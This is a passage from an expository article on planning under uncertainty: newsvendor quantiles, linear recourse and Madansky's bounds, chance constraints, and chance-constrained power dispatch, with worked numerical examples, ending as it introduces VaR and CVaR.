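If σ is 15 instead of 30, the best order is 112.6 and the two expected costs fall by half, to $29.9 and $21.0. A sharper forecast saves money under either method, but with normal demand the plug-in order still costs 42.5% more than the best one. That percentage depends only on the ratio of b to h. With σ back at 30:

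| Shortage cost b | Surplus cost h | Quantile | Best order | Expected cost of ordering 100 | Expected cost of best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4 | 20% | 74.8 | $59.8 | $42.0 |
| $1 | $1 | 50% | 100.0 | $23.9 | $23.9 |
| $2 | $1 | 67% | 112.9 | $35.9 | $32.7 |
| $4 | $1 | 80% | 125.2 | $59.8 | $42.0 |
| $9 | $1 | 90% | 138.4 | $119.7 | $52.6 |

In the second row, the mean is the best order because equal costs make the median the best order, and a symmetric distribution has the same mean and median. Equal costs alone are not enough. If demand is 60 with probability 60% and 160 with probability 40%, the mean is again 100, but the median is 60. With b = h = $1, ordering 60 costs $40 on average and ordering 100 costs $48. The mean can also be the best order when costs are unequal and the distribution is lopsided, if the two effects offset each other. Exponentially distributed demand,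 which has a long right tail, falls below its mean 63% of the time, so the mean is the best order if b is about 1.72 times h.

The order doesn't have to be exact. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) proves that departing from the best order adds a cost of (b + h) times the area between the cumulative probability curve and the level b/(b + h), measured from the best order to the one chosen. This area is tiny close to the best order, so ordering 120 in the main example adds only about $0.70.

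### Arrow, Harris and Marschak

Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should keep for withdrawals. Modern accounts usually trace the newsvendor rule to *Optimal Inventory Policy* (Arrow, Harris and Marschak, 1951). Its one-period model includes the cost of buying and storing each unit, the value of each unit supplied, and a penalty for running out, which can combine a fixed sum with an amount for each missing unit. If there is no fixed sum and there are no bulk discounts, the chance of running out should equal the cost of buying and storing a unit divided by the value of supplying it, including the penalty avoided. In the notation used here, that ratio is h/(b + h), which is the newsvendor rule.

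Their example, however, has only the fixed penalty, which changes the rule. The seller should add stock until the probability density of demand, the height of the bell curve, has fallen to the unit cost divided by the penalty, A. Suppose units cost $1, the penalty is $200 and mean demand is 100. With σ = 30, the best stock is about 142 and runs out 8% of the time. With σ = 15, it is about 127 and runs out 3% of the time. No single quantile level gives both answers, so the newsvendor rule depends on every missing unit costing the same.

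Earlier writers had told managers to pick an acceptable chance of running out of stock. Arrow and colleagues objected that any such choice implies a view of how much a shortage costs, and they suggested checking the chosen chance against the implied cost. If demand is normally distributed and there is no fixed penalty for running out, stocking two standard deviations above mean demand makes sense only if supplying a unit is worth about 44 times what it costs to buy and store. At three standard deviations the ratio rises to 740, and a manager who finds that unreasonably high should hold less stock.

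### A quantile forecast for one product

A seller who knows b and h can ask the forecaster for a single number, the b/(b + h) quantile of demand given today's information, and order that amount. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026) links this approach to quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. On past data, ordinary regression minimises squared error, while quantile regression minimises the newsvendor cost. With b = 4 and h = 1, quantile regression therefore penalises a forecast ten units too low four times as much as one ten units too high.

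A mean and a standard deviation are enough only if the seller also knows the shape of the distribution. Adding skewness and other moments (the averages of ξ, ξ², ξ³ and so on) doesn't necessarily help. Cristi, Russo and Zhang (2026), in *Moment Ambiguity and the Limits of Robust Stochastic Optimization*, construct pairs of demand distributions that have all the same moments but very different quantiles. For example, the best order at the 80% level is 1 unit under one distribution and 200 under the other. Any ordering rule that uses only the moments, even a randomised one, earns less than a tenth of the best possible profit under at least one of the two. Their construction requires small chances of enormous demand. If demand has a known upper limit, the complete list of moments determines the distribution, but nobody has a complete list in practice.

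### Corrective action at several prices

The newsvendor problem is the simplest *two-stage problem with linear recourse*. The planner chooses x at a cost of c per unit, learns ξ, and then takes the cheapest corrective action available. Call the cost of that action Q(x, ξ). The planner minimises

c·x + E[Q(x, ξ)].

The recourse is linear if its costs and constraints are linear. For example, suppose a factory can make goods in advance for $1 each. Once it knows demand, it can make up to 20 more in overtime at $2 each and buy any others from a competitor at $5 each. Surplus goods are worthless. If demand is ξ and the factory makes x goods in advance, the shortfall is s = ξ − x. The recourse cost is zero when s is negative, 2s when s is between 0 and 20, and 5s − 60 when s is above 20.

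On a graph, the recourse cost is a chain of straight lines that gets steeper to the right, because the factory uses the cheaper source first. The same is true of any linear recourse problem with an uncertain requirement, however many products and machines it involves. If we find the cheapest corrective plans for two possible requirements, the average of the two plans meets the average requirement at the average of their costs, because the constraints and costs are linear. The cheapest plan for the average requirement costs no more than that, so the recourse cost is convex in the requirement.

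The straight pieces come from duality, a standard result in linear programming that Shapiro (2009), in the lecture slides *Stochastic Programming*, applies to recourse. The cost of covering a shortfall equals the highest total value that a consistent set of prices can place on it, where consistent means that no corrective action is worth more at those prices than it costs. The set of consistent prices depends on the costs of the actions and not on the shortfall, and it has finitely many corners. Each corner gives one straight line, and the recourse cost is the highest of the lines. For the factory,

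Q = max(0, 2s, 5s − 60).

Suppose demand will be 70, 100 or 130, with equal probability. The plug-in decision is to make 100, at a predicted cost of $100. But if demand is 130, the factory pays another $90 for the missing 30 units, so the expected cost is $130. The factory should make 110, which costs $123.33 on average. Each unit from the 101st to the 110th costs $1 and has a one-in-three chance of replacing a $5 purchase. The next 20 units have the same chance of replacing only $2 of overtime each, so they aren't worth making.

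With several recourse prices, one fixed quantile level no longer settles even a single product. If demand had a continuous distribution, the best x would satisfy

2 × P(ξ > x) + 3 × P(ξ > x + 20) = 1,

which involves the distribution at two points 20 units apart.

The plug-in model can also undervalue flexibility. It predicts no shortfall, so it gives the overtime arrangement no value. Without overtime, the factory's best plan would be to make 130 units for $130, so the arrangement is worth $6.67. The model can also overvalue a backup when the plan for average demand already relies on it. If the factory could make only 80 units in advance, the model would predict that using all 20 units of overtime saves $60 compared with buying from the competitor. The true average saving is $40, because one time in three demand is only 70 and the factory needs no overtime.

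### Madansky's inequalities

Albert Madansky, a statistician at RAND, put bounds on these errors in *Inequalities for Stochastic Linear Programming Problems* (1960). Let f(x, ξ) now include the recourse cost, and let x₀ be the plug-in decision. When the requirement is the only uncertain quantity,

min f(x, μ) ≤ E[min f(x, ξ)] ≤ min E[f(x, ξ)] ≤ E[f(x₀, ξ)],

where each minimum is over x. For the factory the four figures are $100, $100, $123.33 and $130.

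The first is the cost that the plug-in model predicts. The second is the average cost for a planner who learns ξ before choosing x, and by Jensen's inequality it is at least as high as the first. The third is the lowest expected cost for a planner who has to choose x before learning ξ, which cannot be lower than the second. The fourth is the true expected cost of the plug-in decision, which cannot be lower than the third because that decision is one of the planner's options.

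A planner can find the two outer figures without solving the full problem, by getting x₀ from the plug-in model and then averaging. The difference between them is the Jensen gap of the plug-in decision, and the loss from using that decision cannot exceed it. Here the gap is $30 and the loss is $6.67. If the gap is small, the planner can safely use the plug-in decision without solving the full problem. If the gap is large, the plug-in decision may still be good, as the next example shows.

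*Some Results and Problems in Stochastic Linear Programming* (Madansky, 1959) describes a factory that has 100 items and can ship them to an outlet for $1 each before demand is known. If the outlet runs short, it buys the missing items locally for $2 each. Demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 120, so the mean is 95. Shipping 95 items would cost $95 if demand equaled the mean. The expected cost is actually $107.50, but no other shipment has a lower one. Shipping the mean is best here because a surplus item wastes $1, a missing item costs an extra $1, and the distribution is symmetric. Madansky instead attributes the result to the cost being linear in demand, but the cost has a bend where demand equals the shipment. If the local price were $2.50, a missing item would cost an extra $1.50, and the factory should ship all 100.

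The paper's general condition for certainty equivalence is sound, and amounts to the linear form g(x) + h(ξ) + ξ·Φ(x). It is more restrictive than it looks when ξ is an uncertain requirement. With linear recourse, the cost plotted against x and ξ is a surface made of flat pieces. On each piece the effect of ξ on cost doesn't vary with x, so Φ must be constant. The condition then holds only if the requirement doesn't affect the best x. An example is a company that can buy or sell any difference afterwards at the same price p. Its cost is c·x + p(ξ − x), so whatever the forecast, it should make as much as it can if c is below p and nothing if c is above p. In other cases the mean can still be right, but only for particular distributions or because the decision sits at a corner.

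The planner can find an upper bound on the lowest expected cost using only the mean and range of demand, by moving all the probability to the two ends of the range while keeping the mean the same. This never lowers the expected cost of any decision, because a convex cost curve never rises above the line joining its ends. *Bounds for Stochastic Programs in Particular for Recourse Problems* (Dupacova, 1995) reviews this Edmundson–Madansky bound and its extensions. For the first factory, demand becomes 70 or 130 with equal probability, and the lowest expected cost is $130. The lowest expected cost is therefore between $100 and $130 for any distribution on that range with a mean of 100. With many uncertain quantities, the bound is easy to compute only in special cases, such as when the quantities are independent.

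Planners who distrust averages sometimes use pessimistic values instead. Madansky (1960) compares the two practices in *Use of the "expected value solution" in linear programming under uncertainty* and calls the pessimistic one the "fat" technique. At the first factory, planning for 130 units costs $130, the same as planning for the mean.

### Uncertain prices

For prices, unlike requirements, the mean is enough if the planner learns the price only after making every decision, as it was for the smelter.

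Suppose a factory can make a part now for $4 or wait and buy it on the market next month, when the price will be $2 or $8 with equal probability. If it has to commit now, it should make the part, because buying costs $5 on average. But suppose a supplier will also sell the part next month for a fixed $5, and the factory can see the market price before choosing where to buy. Then the factory should wait, because it will pay either $2 or $5, an average of $3.50. A planner who uses only the mean market price of $5 would still make the part for $4.

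The plug-in model overstates the cost of waiting here, whereas it understates cost when the requirement is uncertain. The recourse cost is now the smaller of the market price p and 5, which is concave in p. Dupacova explains that, in general, recourse cost is convex in the requirements and concave in the prices of corrective actions. A planner who is unsure of both therefore cannot tell from Jensen's inequality alone whether the plug-in cost is too high or too low. *Expected Objective Value of a Stochastic Linear Program* likewise finds that, under certain conditions, more uncertainty about the objective's coefficients shifts the expected optimum in the opposite direction to more uncertainty about the requirements.

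### Several products

A risk-neutral seller of many products can still order each one's own quantile if nothing connects them. Expected costs add up, so it makes no difference whether the demands rise and fall together. A shared budget or storeroom changes this. Turken, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *The Multi-product Newsvendor Problem*, review a method that George Hadley and Thomson Whitin published in 1963. If product i takes up sᵢ units of space, the seller should choose xᵢ so that

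P(ξᵢ ≤ xᵢ) = (bᵢ − λsᵢ)/(bᵢ + hᵢ).

Here λ (lambda) is the expected saving from one more unit of space. It is zero if there is room for everything. Otherwise the seller raises λ, which lowers every order, until the orders just fit.

Suppose two products both have b = $4, h = $1 and normally distributed demand with a mean of 100. The standard deviation of demand is 10 for the steady product and 40 for the erratic one. Each item takes up one unit of space.

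| Space available | Quantile for both | Steady product | Erratic product | Value of one more unit of space (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 80% | 108.4 | 133.7 | $0 |
| 220 | 66% | 104 | 116 | $0.72 |
| 180 | 34% | 96 | 84 | $2.28 |

The seller stocks more of the erratic product when space is plentiful and less of it when space is scarce. A planner who uses only the means would leave 20 units of space empty in the second case. In the third case, that planner would consider all splits with at most 100 units of each product equally good.

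The forecaster can't know in advance which quantile to report, because λ depends on the demand for every product. The seller therefore needs each product's whole distribution, or at least a good range of its quantiles, but doesn't need to know how the demands are related. The formula can also give negative order quantities when space is very tight. Turken and colleagues describe procedures that remove the products that benefit least from the space and then solve for the rest.

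When customers substitute one product for another, the connection between the products' demands does affect how much to stock. Rudi and Netessine (2003) study the case where a fixed share of disappointed customers switch to each other product. As an extreme case, suppose a shop sells two flavours of yoghurt, and anyone who can't get one will take the other. Demand for each is 80 or 120 pots with equal probability, and again b = $4 and h = $1. The 80% quantile of demand for each flavour is 120, so a shop that plans for them separately stocks 240 pots in total.

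That total is right if both flavours sell well on the same days, because total demand is then 160 or 240. If one always sells well when the other sells badly, total demand is 200 every day. The shop can then stock 100 of each and serve every customer, while a stock of 240 wastes $40 a day. Each flavour's forecast is the same in both cases, so the shop could not work out what to order even from the complete distribution for each flavour. If only some customers will switch flavours, the shop may need still more detail. *Inventory Policies for Two Products under Poisson Demand* (2015) notes that sales then depend on when each customer arrives as well as on total demand, because someone who switches early may take a pot that a later customer wanted.

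## Limits that must hold with a given probability

The newsvendor rule needs a cost for each missing unit, and sometimes nobody can supply one. An overloaded power line, for example, may do no harm or may set off a blackout. The grid's operator may find it easier to say how often the line may exceed its limit and look for the cheapest plan that meets that condition. A requirement that a limit hold with at least a stated probability is called a *chance constraint*.

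Charnes, Cooper and Symonds used the idea in 1958 to plan heating oil production. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) set out a general method for plans that unfold over several periods. They then asked when an ordinary optimisation problem with no random quantities gives the same answer, and called such a problem a deterministic equivalent (Charnes and Cooper, 1963, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*).

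Write a limit as g(x, ξ) ≤ 0, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest acceptable probability of breaking it. An *individual* chance constraint applies to one limit:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

A *joint* chance constraint applies to several limits at once:

P(g₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0 and … and gₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε.

Ten individual constraints at 95% allow each limit to fail on up to one day in twenty, possibly on different days. A joint constraint at 95% requires all ten limits to hold together on at least nineteen days in twenty.

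### Meeting a limit only at the mean

Suppose a town's peak demand tomorrow, ξ, has a mean of 100 megawatts (MW) and a standard deviation of 10 MW, and the utility has to arrange capacity x tonight. The plug-in decision replaces ξ with its mean, so the limit ξ ≤ x becomes 100 ≤ x. Each megawatt of capacity has a fixed price, so the utility buys exactly 100 MW. If the forecast errors are symmetric, the town runs short about half the time. The cost doesn't depend on demand, so using the mean would be safe if the limit did not contain ξ.

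If ten towns with independent demands all plan this way, they all have enough power on about one day in a thousand (½¹⁰ is 1/1,024). A single town can run short more than half the time if its forecast errors are lopsided. If demand is 101 MW with probability 99% and 1 MW with probability 1%, the mean is again 100 MW and the standard deviation is still about 10 MW, but the town runs short 99% of the time.

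### The mean plus a margin

If demand is normally distributed, the probability of covering it depends only on how many standard deviations x lies above the mean. Let z be the number of standard deviations that a normal quantity stays below with probability 1 − ε. The chance constraint then becomes

x ≥ μ + zσ.

For a 95% probability, z is 1.645 and the town needs about 116 MW. This is the 95% quantile, which a newsvendor would also choose if a shortage cost 19 times as much as a surplus.

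A planner who knows only the mean and standard deviation needs a much larger margin. Let t be the margin, and let u be any number that is zero or more. Demand can exceed the mean by t only if (ξ − μ + u)² is at least (t + u)². A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with a probability of at most its average divided by that level, so

P(ξ − μ ≥ t) ≤ E[(ξ − μ + u)²]/(t + u)² = (σ² + u²)/(t + u)².

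The right-hand side is smallest when u = σ²/t, which gives *Cantelli's inequality*:

P(ξ − μ ≥ t) ≤ σ²/(σ² + t²).

Setting the bound equal to ε gives a margin of t = σ√((1 − ε)/ε). For 95%, ε is 0.05 and the margin is 4.36 standard deviations, so the town needs about 144 MW.

| Required probability | Capacity if demand is normal | Capacity if only the mean and standard deviation are known |
|---|---|---|
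| 90% | 112.8 MW | 130.0 MW |
| 95% | 116.4 MW | 143.6 MW |
| 99% | 123.3 MW | 199.5 MW |
| 99.9% | 130.9 MW | 416.1 MW |

The last column cannot be lower without more information. With 140 MW, for instance, some distribution with the same mean and standard deviation leaves the town short about 5.9% of the time. But such distributions have odd shapes, with a small lump of probability far from the rest. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (Brock, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions power researchers who assume the distribution has a single peak to get a less cautious answer. For the town, that assumption reduces the 144 MW to about 128 MW.

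The normal rule can work well even in large problems. *Efficient Multi-Market Scheduling of Virtual Power Plants via Spectral Representation of Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to a virtual power plant, a group of small energy sources that one operator schedules together. Of 161,613 limits allowed to fail 5% of the time, 31 failed more often than that in 10,000 simulated outcomes. The worst failed 5.17% of the time, an excess small enough to be sampling noise. The simulation tested the approximation, but it drew its outcomes from the same uncertainty model as the schedule, so it did not test the forecast.

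### When the decision multiplies the unknown quantities

A feed mill needs at least 100 kg of protein in a batch. It can buy from two suppliers, whose sacks both contain 10 kg of protein on average. The content varies from delivery to delivery with a standard deviation of 1 kg per sack, but all the sacks in one delivery are alike. If the mill buys x₁ and x₂ sacks, it gets ξ₁x₁ + ξ₂x₂ kg of protein, with variance

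σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + 2Cov(ξ₁, ξ₂)x₁x₂.

For any number of suppliers, the compact way to write this is xᵀΣx, where x is the list of quantities and Σ (capital sigma) is the *covariance matrix*, a table of all the variances and covariances. If the contents are jointly normal, so is the total, and the chance constraint becomes

μᵀx − z√(xᵀΣx) ≥ 100,

where μᵀx is the mean total. For an upper limit, the margin is added instead of subtracted.

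The safety margin z√(xᵀΣx) now depends on the decision, much as the variability of output depended on the government's policy in Brainard's model. Suppose the two suppliers' errors are independent and the target is 95%. If the mill uses one supplier, it needs 11.97 sacks, including a margin of 19.7 kg. If it splits the order evenly, it needs only 11.32 sacks, including a margin of 13.2 kg, because a poor delivery from one supplier is often offset by a good one from the other.

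If the first supplier charges $20 a sack and the second $21, the plug-in decision is to buy ten sacks from the first, which fails half the time. A planner who adds a fixed margin of 19.7 kg meets the target for $239, but still buys only from the first supplier, because the fixed margin doesn't reflect the benefit of using the second. Splitting the order evenly between the two meets the same target for $232.

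### Convex and non-convex limits

Optimisation programs can solve large problems quickly and reliably if the permitted decisions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two permitted decisions is also permitted. A single limit of the form ξ ≤ x always gives a convex set, because x only has to be at least a certain quantile of ξ. The normal constraint with √(xᵀΣx) also gives one if ε is at most 50%, because z is then zero or positive and the square root is a convex function of x. The result is a *second-order cone program*, a standard type of convex problem. It stays convex if Cantelli's multiplier replaces z.

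Other chance constraints can fail the test, because the average of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. Suppose a utility stations mobile generators in two towns. A storm hits the northern town on 4% of days and the southern town on a different 4%, and either storm creates a need for ten generators. The utility wants to meet all needs on 95% of days. Placing ten generators in the north meets this target, since the plan fails on only 4% of days, and so does placing ten in the south. The average of these two plans, five in each town, fails on 8% of days. Solving the problem therefore requires choosing which storm to leave uncovered, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of towns.

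*Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, a 1965 paper by Miller and Wagner, examines when joint constraints avoid this problem. If the requirements ξ₁ to ξₘ are independent, the probability of meeting them all is a product, and taking logarithms turns the joint constraint into

log P(ξ₁ ≤ x₁) + … + log P(ξₘ ≤ xₘ) ≥ log(1 − ε).

For normal requirements each term is concave, so the permitted set is convex. András Prékopa later extended the result to correlated normal requirements. A program still has to compute the probability that many correlated quantities all stay below their limits, usually by numerical approximation.

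Planners often avoid that calculation by dividing the allowed failure probability among the limits. The probability that at least one limit fails is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities (Bonferroni's inequality), so ten limits that each fail at most 0.5% of the time all hold at least 95% of the time. For ten towns like the one above, this raises each margin from 16.4 to 25.8 MW. Almost all of that increase is needed if the towns' demands are independent, because the exact margin is then 25.7 MW, but 16.4 MW is enough if the demands rise and fall together. Brock and colleagues call the method highly conservative for this reason.

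### Replacing the probability with samples

*Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes the *scenario approach*, which draws N scenarios from the predictive distribution and requires the limits to hold in every one. If the limits are convex in x for each scenario, the whole problem is convex.

Under this approach, the town builds enough capacity for the highest of the N draws. This misses the 95% target only if every draw falls below the 95% quantile, which has a probability of 0.95ᴺ. With 90 draws, that probability is below 1%. The drawback is excess capacity, since building for the highest of 90 draws leaves the town short only 1.1% of the time on average, while the target allows 5%. Problems with more decision variables need more draws, about 370 for ten variables at the same level of confidence.

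*Sample average approximation* also works for chance constraints. The plan must satisfy the limits in all but a fraction ε of the scenarios. *Explicit Ensemble Learning Surrogate for Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2025) gives the usual formulation, in which each scenario has a variable equal to one if the plan may break the limits there and zero otherwise. With 100 scenarios and a 5% allowance, at most five of these variables can equal one. There are about 75 million ways to choose the five, so the program needs a search method that avoids trying each one. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, review methods that make large cases solvable.

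This second method is less cautious than the first and can be too optimistic. If the town covers 95 of 100 sampled demands, it will run short on 5.9% of days on average, and on more than that if the sampled demands happen to be unusually low.

A third method limits CVaR, the average over the worst fraction ε of outcomes. In the town's case, unused capacity counts as a negative shortage. If the average shortage over the worst 5% of days is zero or less, a real shortage can occur on at most 5% of days. The town would need about 121 MW to meet this limit, slightly more than the exact requirement of 116 MW. However, the constraint is convex whenever the original limits are. It can also handle a joint constraint if it is applied, in each outcome, to the limit that is closest to failing or has failed by the most.

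### Dispatching power plants

Grid operators set the output of power plants by solving *optimal power flow*, the problem of finding the cheapest way to meet demand without exceeding the limits of any plant or line. They typically solve it every fifteen minutes to an hour, using forecasts of demand and wind. In between, automatic controls cancel out forecast errors by adjusting some of the plants, each of which covers a fixed share of the total error.

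*Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Bienstock, Chertkov and Harnett, 2012; published in *SIAM Review* in 2014) gives the standard chance-constrained version. Its main innovation is to choose each plant's share of the corrections together with its scheduled output. Suppose a wind farm and a gas plant stand at one end of a line, a second gas plant stands at the other end, and the wind forecast has a standard error of 30 MW. If the nearby plant makes all the corrections, the flow on the line doesn't change. If the distant plant makes a share *a* of them, the flow has a standard deviation of 30*a* MW, and a 95% constraint requires a margin of 49*a* MW. The operator can therefore free up room on the line by giving the distant plant a smaller share.

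Bienstock and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed wind errors and a linear approximation of the physics. Each line then has its own constraints, which require the mean flow plus z standard deviations to stay within the line's limit, and the problem is a second-order cone program. Commercial solvers failed on the large cases when given the whole program at once. The paper's method starts without most of the cone constraints and adds linear approximations of those that the current solution violates. This took 5 to 30 seconds.

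They first tested plug-in dispatch on a standard network with 118 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect. Four wind farms supplied 5% of demand, and the errors in their forecasts had a standard deviation of 30% of mean output. Every line was safely within its limit when wind output matched the forecast, but five lines each exceeded their limit at least 8% of the time once the wind varied.

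A larger test used the Polish grid, with 2,746 buses and 20% of power from 18 wind farms. Plug-in dispatch overloaded two lines half the time and another a third of the time. A line scheduled to run exactly at its limit would exceed it half the time if errors were symmetric. Chance-constrained dispatch cut the highest overload probability by a factor of 200 and raised costs by less than 1%. In a smaller network, the changes it made to plant outputs had no obvious connection to the location of the overloaded lines, so an operator could not have found them by adjusting the nearest plants.

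These tests drew the wind errors from the assumed normal distribution. Bienstock and colleagues also drew them from other distributions. With a 2.27% target, the worst overload rate was 4.57% for a very lopsided distribution and 1.32% for a logistic one. Yi, Maldonado and Subramanyam (2025), in *Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow Using Constraint-Informed Statistical Estimation*, tested a 118-bus network with ten wind units and a 5% target. The constraints held when errors were normal. With extremely heavy-tailed errors and a conventional statistical fit, the limit that failed most often did so about 20% of the time.

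Yi and colleagues reduced that to just under 10% by fitting distributions directly to the quantities each limit depends on, instead of first fitting one to all ten wind units together. A plant's limit depends only on the total wind error, and a line's limit depends on that total and one weighted sum of the errors. With fifteen days of real errors from the Nord Pool power market, their method again did better than the conventional one but still missed the target. A forecaster who knows the limits can therefore supply something much simpler than the joint distribution of every wind farm's output, though it still has to be accurate in the tails.

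### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Fiona

*Compound Climate Risk-Aware Electricity Dispatch* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests dispatch for 21 September 2022 on a simplified model of Puerto Rico's grid. About 950,000 customers still had no power that day after Hurricane Fiona. The model has 102 buses, 128 lines and transformers, 29 generating units and 430 MW of batteries. The main unknowns are when each of 948 local circuits will return to service and how hot the weather will be, since heat raises demand and slows repair crews.

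They scheduled one day in several ways. The plug-in schedule used only expected demand, while the others allowed a 10% chance of breaking any individual limit. They then simulated 10,000 days. The total cost below includes $189 for each megawatt-hour of emergency help that a schedule needed.

| Schedule | Operating cost (plug-in = 100) | Total cost (plug-in = 100) | Failure rate of worst generator limit | Failure rate of worst battery energy limit |
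|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 100 | 100 | 88% | 0% |
| Risk limits, each hour treated separately | 105.0 | 78.6 | 0% | 31% |
| Risk limits, whole course of repairs | 108.7 | 70.1 | 0% | 2.6% |

The plug-in schedule looked cheapest but needed emergency help on every simulated day. The second schedule used risk limits but treated a circuit's status as independent from one hour to the next. But a circuit that returns early stays connected and keeps drawing power, so errors in the predicted battery charge accumulate. This schedule failed 31% of the time, and tightening or loosening its 10% target barely changed that rate because the mistake was assuming the hours were independent. A schedule that kept the separate weather scenarios but still treated hours as independent failed 17% of the time.

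The last schedule kept well within its 10% allowance because Cai and colleagues enforce the limits through entropic value-at-risk, a measure even more cautious than CVaR. The simulated days came from the same model that produced this schedule, so the test favours it over the others. The comparison shows how much the dependence matters if the model is right, but the schedule could perform worse in a real storm.

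### The size of a violation

Under a chance constraint, a shortage of 1 MW counts the same as a shortage of 1,000 MW. In the storm example, a utility with ten generators in the north could station five more in the south and halve the shortage there. The probability of a shortage would remain 4%, so the cheapest plan that meets the constraint puts no generators in the south.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson made a broader case against the method in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981). They compared it with models that include the cost of recourse and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They also argued that a chance constraint and a penalty can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. For the seller who paid a fixed $200 for running out of stock, an 8% chance constraint gives the right order when σ is 30 but too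 little stock when σ is 15, although the penalty is the same.

Better forecasts can even raise costs under a chance constraint. If only the northern town faced storms, the utility could meet its 95% target with no generators. If it knew each evening whether a storm was coming, and had to meet the same target every day, it would have to rent ten generators before each storm. The extra expense may well be worthwhile, but the constraint doesn't account for the benefit of preventing shortages. The utility could avoid this increase by applying the 95% target to the year as a whole, but that would leave the town exposed on days when the utility knows a storm is coming.

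Bienstock and colleagues defend the probability limit for power lines on physical grounds. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and the longer it stays hot, the more likely it is to touch something and shut down. Ideally, they would limit the fraction of time each line spends overloaded, and they use the probability of overload as a stand-in. This is a good reason to count how often overloads happen, but they also acknowledge that how fast a line heats up depends on the size of the overload.

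Other methods keep the constraint but change what it measures. *Optimal Power Flow with Weighted Chance Constraints and General Policies* (2015) gives larger overloads more weight and limits the average weight instead of the probability. Limiting CVaR also accounts for their size. Cai and colleagues keep a separate limit for each piece of equipment but report the amount of emergency help and put a price on it. If a planner can price each missing unit with some confidence, minimising expected cost with recourse is more direct. Chance constraints make most sense when that price is very uncertain or when a regulator has set the required reliability.

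### When a fixed margin is enough

Operators traditionally protect grids with fixed reserves. Under the N-1 rule, they hold enough spare generation to replace the largest single plant. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* (2026) contrasts this with a newer rule from Energinet, Denmark's grid operator. The newer rule lets wind farms and groups of flexible consumers sell reserves if they have at least a 90% probability of delivering them.

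A requirement that a single limit hold with a given probability (an individual chance constraint) can be replaced exactly by a fixed margin if the decision changes neither the forecast errors nor their effect on the limited quantity. For a power line whose limit may be exceeded with probability at most ε, the margin is the 1 − ε quantile of the error in the line's flow. The operator can then plan with the average forecast, as long as the scheduled flow stays at least that margin below the limit. Balaraman, Srinivasan and Sundar (2026) prove in *Conformal Margins for Electrical Transmission Capacity Under Fixed Balancing Policies* that this holds, in the usual linear approximation, when each plant corrects a fixed share of the forecast error and no plant reaches its own limit while doing so. The equivalence can fail if the operator changes the shares or switches plants on or off.

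They tested such margins on a network with 73 buses and 120 lines, using recorded forecast errors for sunny hours in July. Plug-in dispatch overloaded some lines by up to 15%. They then calculated a margin for each line from past errors, aiming for 90% coverage, and adjusted the schedule to keep those margins. All lines stayed within limits in 131 of 132 test cases, and the average cost rose by 1.46%.

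This success was largely due to spare capacity. The errors stayed within every line's margin at once in only 5.3% of cases, but most lines were far enough below their limits that this did not matter. In a more crowded network, the same margins could protect much less. Margins wide enough to cover the errors on all lines at once were so large that they could leave no workable schedule.

A cruder method is to lower every line's limit by the same percentage. Bienstock and colleagues lowered the limits by 10% in a 39-bus test with 30% wind power, and plug-in dispatch still overloaded five lines more than 5% of the time. Cutting wind power to 5% solved the problem but made generation almost five times as expensive as chance-constrained dispatch with 30% wind. Most of the extra cost presumably came from losing wind power, which the test treated as free.

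A fixed margin can also meet the limit on average but be too large or too small on most days. Suppose the standard deviation of the town's demand is 5 MW on calm days and 15 MW on unsettled ones, and the two are equally common. A fixed margin of about 19 MW covers demand 95% of the time overall, but it fails on 10% of unsettled days and almost never on calm ones. Margins of 8 and 25 MW would give 95% on both kinds of day and average only 16 MW. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) compares reserves based on past errors with reserves based on a forecast distribution for the day, and reports a similar pattern. The method based on past errors held more upward reserve, for unexpected shortages, than the risk limit required. After about the first eight hours, it also held too little downward reserve, for unexpected surpluses, given the day's forecast.

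## Objectives that give extra weight to bad outcomes

A chance constraint rules out plans that fail too often. A cautious planner can also change the objective to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. The mean forecast may then not be enough to find the best plan, even if cost is linear in the unknown quantity.

Suppose the smelter needs 1,000 megawatt-hours of electricity next month. It can pay the market price, which will be $40 or $80 per megawatt-hour with equal probability, or sign a contract today at $62. The cost of either option is linear in the market price, so a risk-neutral owner needs only the mean of $60 and should pay the market price, which saves $2,000 on average. But an $80,000 bill might leave the owner unable to pay wages. An owner who compares the average bills in the worst 10% of outcomes will sign the contract, because those averages are $80,000 at the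 market price and $62,000 under the contract.

The earlier proof that the mean is enough when costs are linear does not apply here, because the owner's objective is not the average cost.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let L be the loss from a decision, with a gain counted as a negative loss. The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level β is the β quantile of L. If the 95% VaR is $1 million, there is a 95% chance that the loss will be at most $1 million. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1 − β of outcomes, here the worst 5%.

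Limiting the 95% VaR is the same as putting a 95% chance constraint on the loss, so it also ignores how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives an example with a portfolio of Japanese shares and options. After one hedge, the portfolio's 95% VaR was negative, meaning that it would make at least a certain profit 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, its average loss was almost six times that profit.

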